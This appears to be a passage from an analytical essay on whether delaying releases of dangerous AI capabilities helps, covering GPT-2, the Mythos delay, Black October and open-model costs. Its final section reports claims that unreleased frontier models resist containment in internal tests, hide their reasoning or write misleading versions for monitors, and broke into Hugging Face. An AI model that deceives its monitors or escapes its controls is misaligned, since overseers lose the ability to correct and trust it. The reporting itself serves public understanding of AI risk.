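The shorter delays produced more than Google's did. OpenAI spent the nine months of GPT-2's staged release studying misuse and building a detector, which it learned wasn't accurate enough to rely on. Anthropic's partners spent the months after April 2026 finding and repairing flaws. Both companies expected the delay to end soon and had given specific people work to do before then. Google had given nobody outside the company a task or a deadline.

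A security fix protects users only once the update reaches them. Firefox's developers publish code changes before then, so an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A few months' delay therefore helps most where updates reach people quickly.

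Slower organisations get less from the delay. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, who criticises the release of dangerous open models, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right about attacks on software that many organisations share, if they install the defence.

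Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, has questioned whether the delay of Mythos achieved much. He wrote in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, there would have been more attacks but the world would have been "more or less fine". A rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected it.

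Black October doesn't settle the question, because a surge in disclosures can reflect both more danger and more repair. Companies often disclose a vulnerability because a defender found it and somebody is fixing it. But Black October does make the head start look more valuable than it did in September, since security teams were under strain even with several months' notice.

### What people lose by waiting

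A delay also postpones whatever good the capability would do. People who lost their speech between 2016 and 2023 couldn't use a commercial version of VoCo, and some of them won't have lived to use ElevenLabs. AISI itself lists benefits of open models that closed ones can't fully provide, including private use, freedom from a supplier's later changes and some kinds of safety research. Open models are also cheaper. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

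Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, makes the wider case against leaving AI to a few owners. He describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has hardly any commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. He argues that none of them could have rented what they built. These are good reasons to have open models in general, but they concern small, specialised tools. A four-month delay in releasing a model that builds exploits would hardly affect the farmers.

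The objection about power applies more directly, because a company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it and, under restricted access, also chooses who else can use it. While the delay lasts, the company and its partners have an advantage over everyone they left out. Z.ai made much the same objection to Project Glasswing, but Anthropic could reduce this imbalance by giving more defenders access, without publishing the weights.

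### The restraint that nobody hears about

The table includes only withheld capabilities that somebody later released, so it can't show how often restraint fails. If developers withheld twenty capabilities and rivals released six of them, a table of those six would show restraint failing every time, although it had failed only 30% of the time.

The missing cases are hard to find, because a company that holds something back has little reason to mention it. Voice Engine existed for more than a year before OpenAI revealed that it could clone voices, and Gopher was secret for about as long. Withholding may also be most likely to fail in the cases that become public. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its copying more than anything else did, and Jack Clark suspects that OpenAI's announcement similarly sped up the copying of GPT-2.

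The opposite mistake is to count every capability that nobody has yet released as successfully withheld. If a company withheld a capability last month, other developers have had little time to release it. A fair count would follow each capability for the same number of years from the day its developer withheld it, but nobody has the records to do that.

There are few clear examples of a withheld capability staying out of the public's reach. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights and Adobe never sold VoCo, but other developers have long since released something better. Google has held back face search for fifteen years, but the public can use it elsewhere. How much one company's withholding affects public access depends on what its competitors release.

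A mass-market wearable that identifies strangers by name comes closest to being a capability that has stayed withheld. Facebook had a crude prototype in early 2017, and no large company sells such a device yet. But the capability has not been fully withheld, because outsiders have added it to Meta's glasses themselves. Companies may have held back as much from fear of lawsuits as from ethical concerns, and they may also have doubted that people would buy it.

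### A test under way

The models that Mills described on 24 November 2026 are a case that can be followed from near its beginning. Her sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic each have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

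Neither company has promised to withhold these models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security.

The delay ends when any developer offers the public an equally capable model. The recent lags suggest that this will take months rather than years, but those lags are measured from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the withheld models are six months ahead of the best public model, and open models are three months behind it, an open model would need about nine months to match the withheld ones at the present pace.

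Matching a withheld model could take longer, because rivals can't train on its answers. But they know what is possible. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is better publicity than GPT-3 had. OpenAI and Anthropic are also each other's closest competitors, and in April one of them waited sixteen days.

Keeping these models off the market would not by itself make the restraint a success. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".
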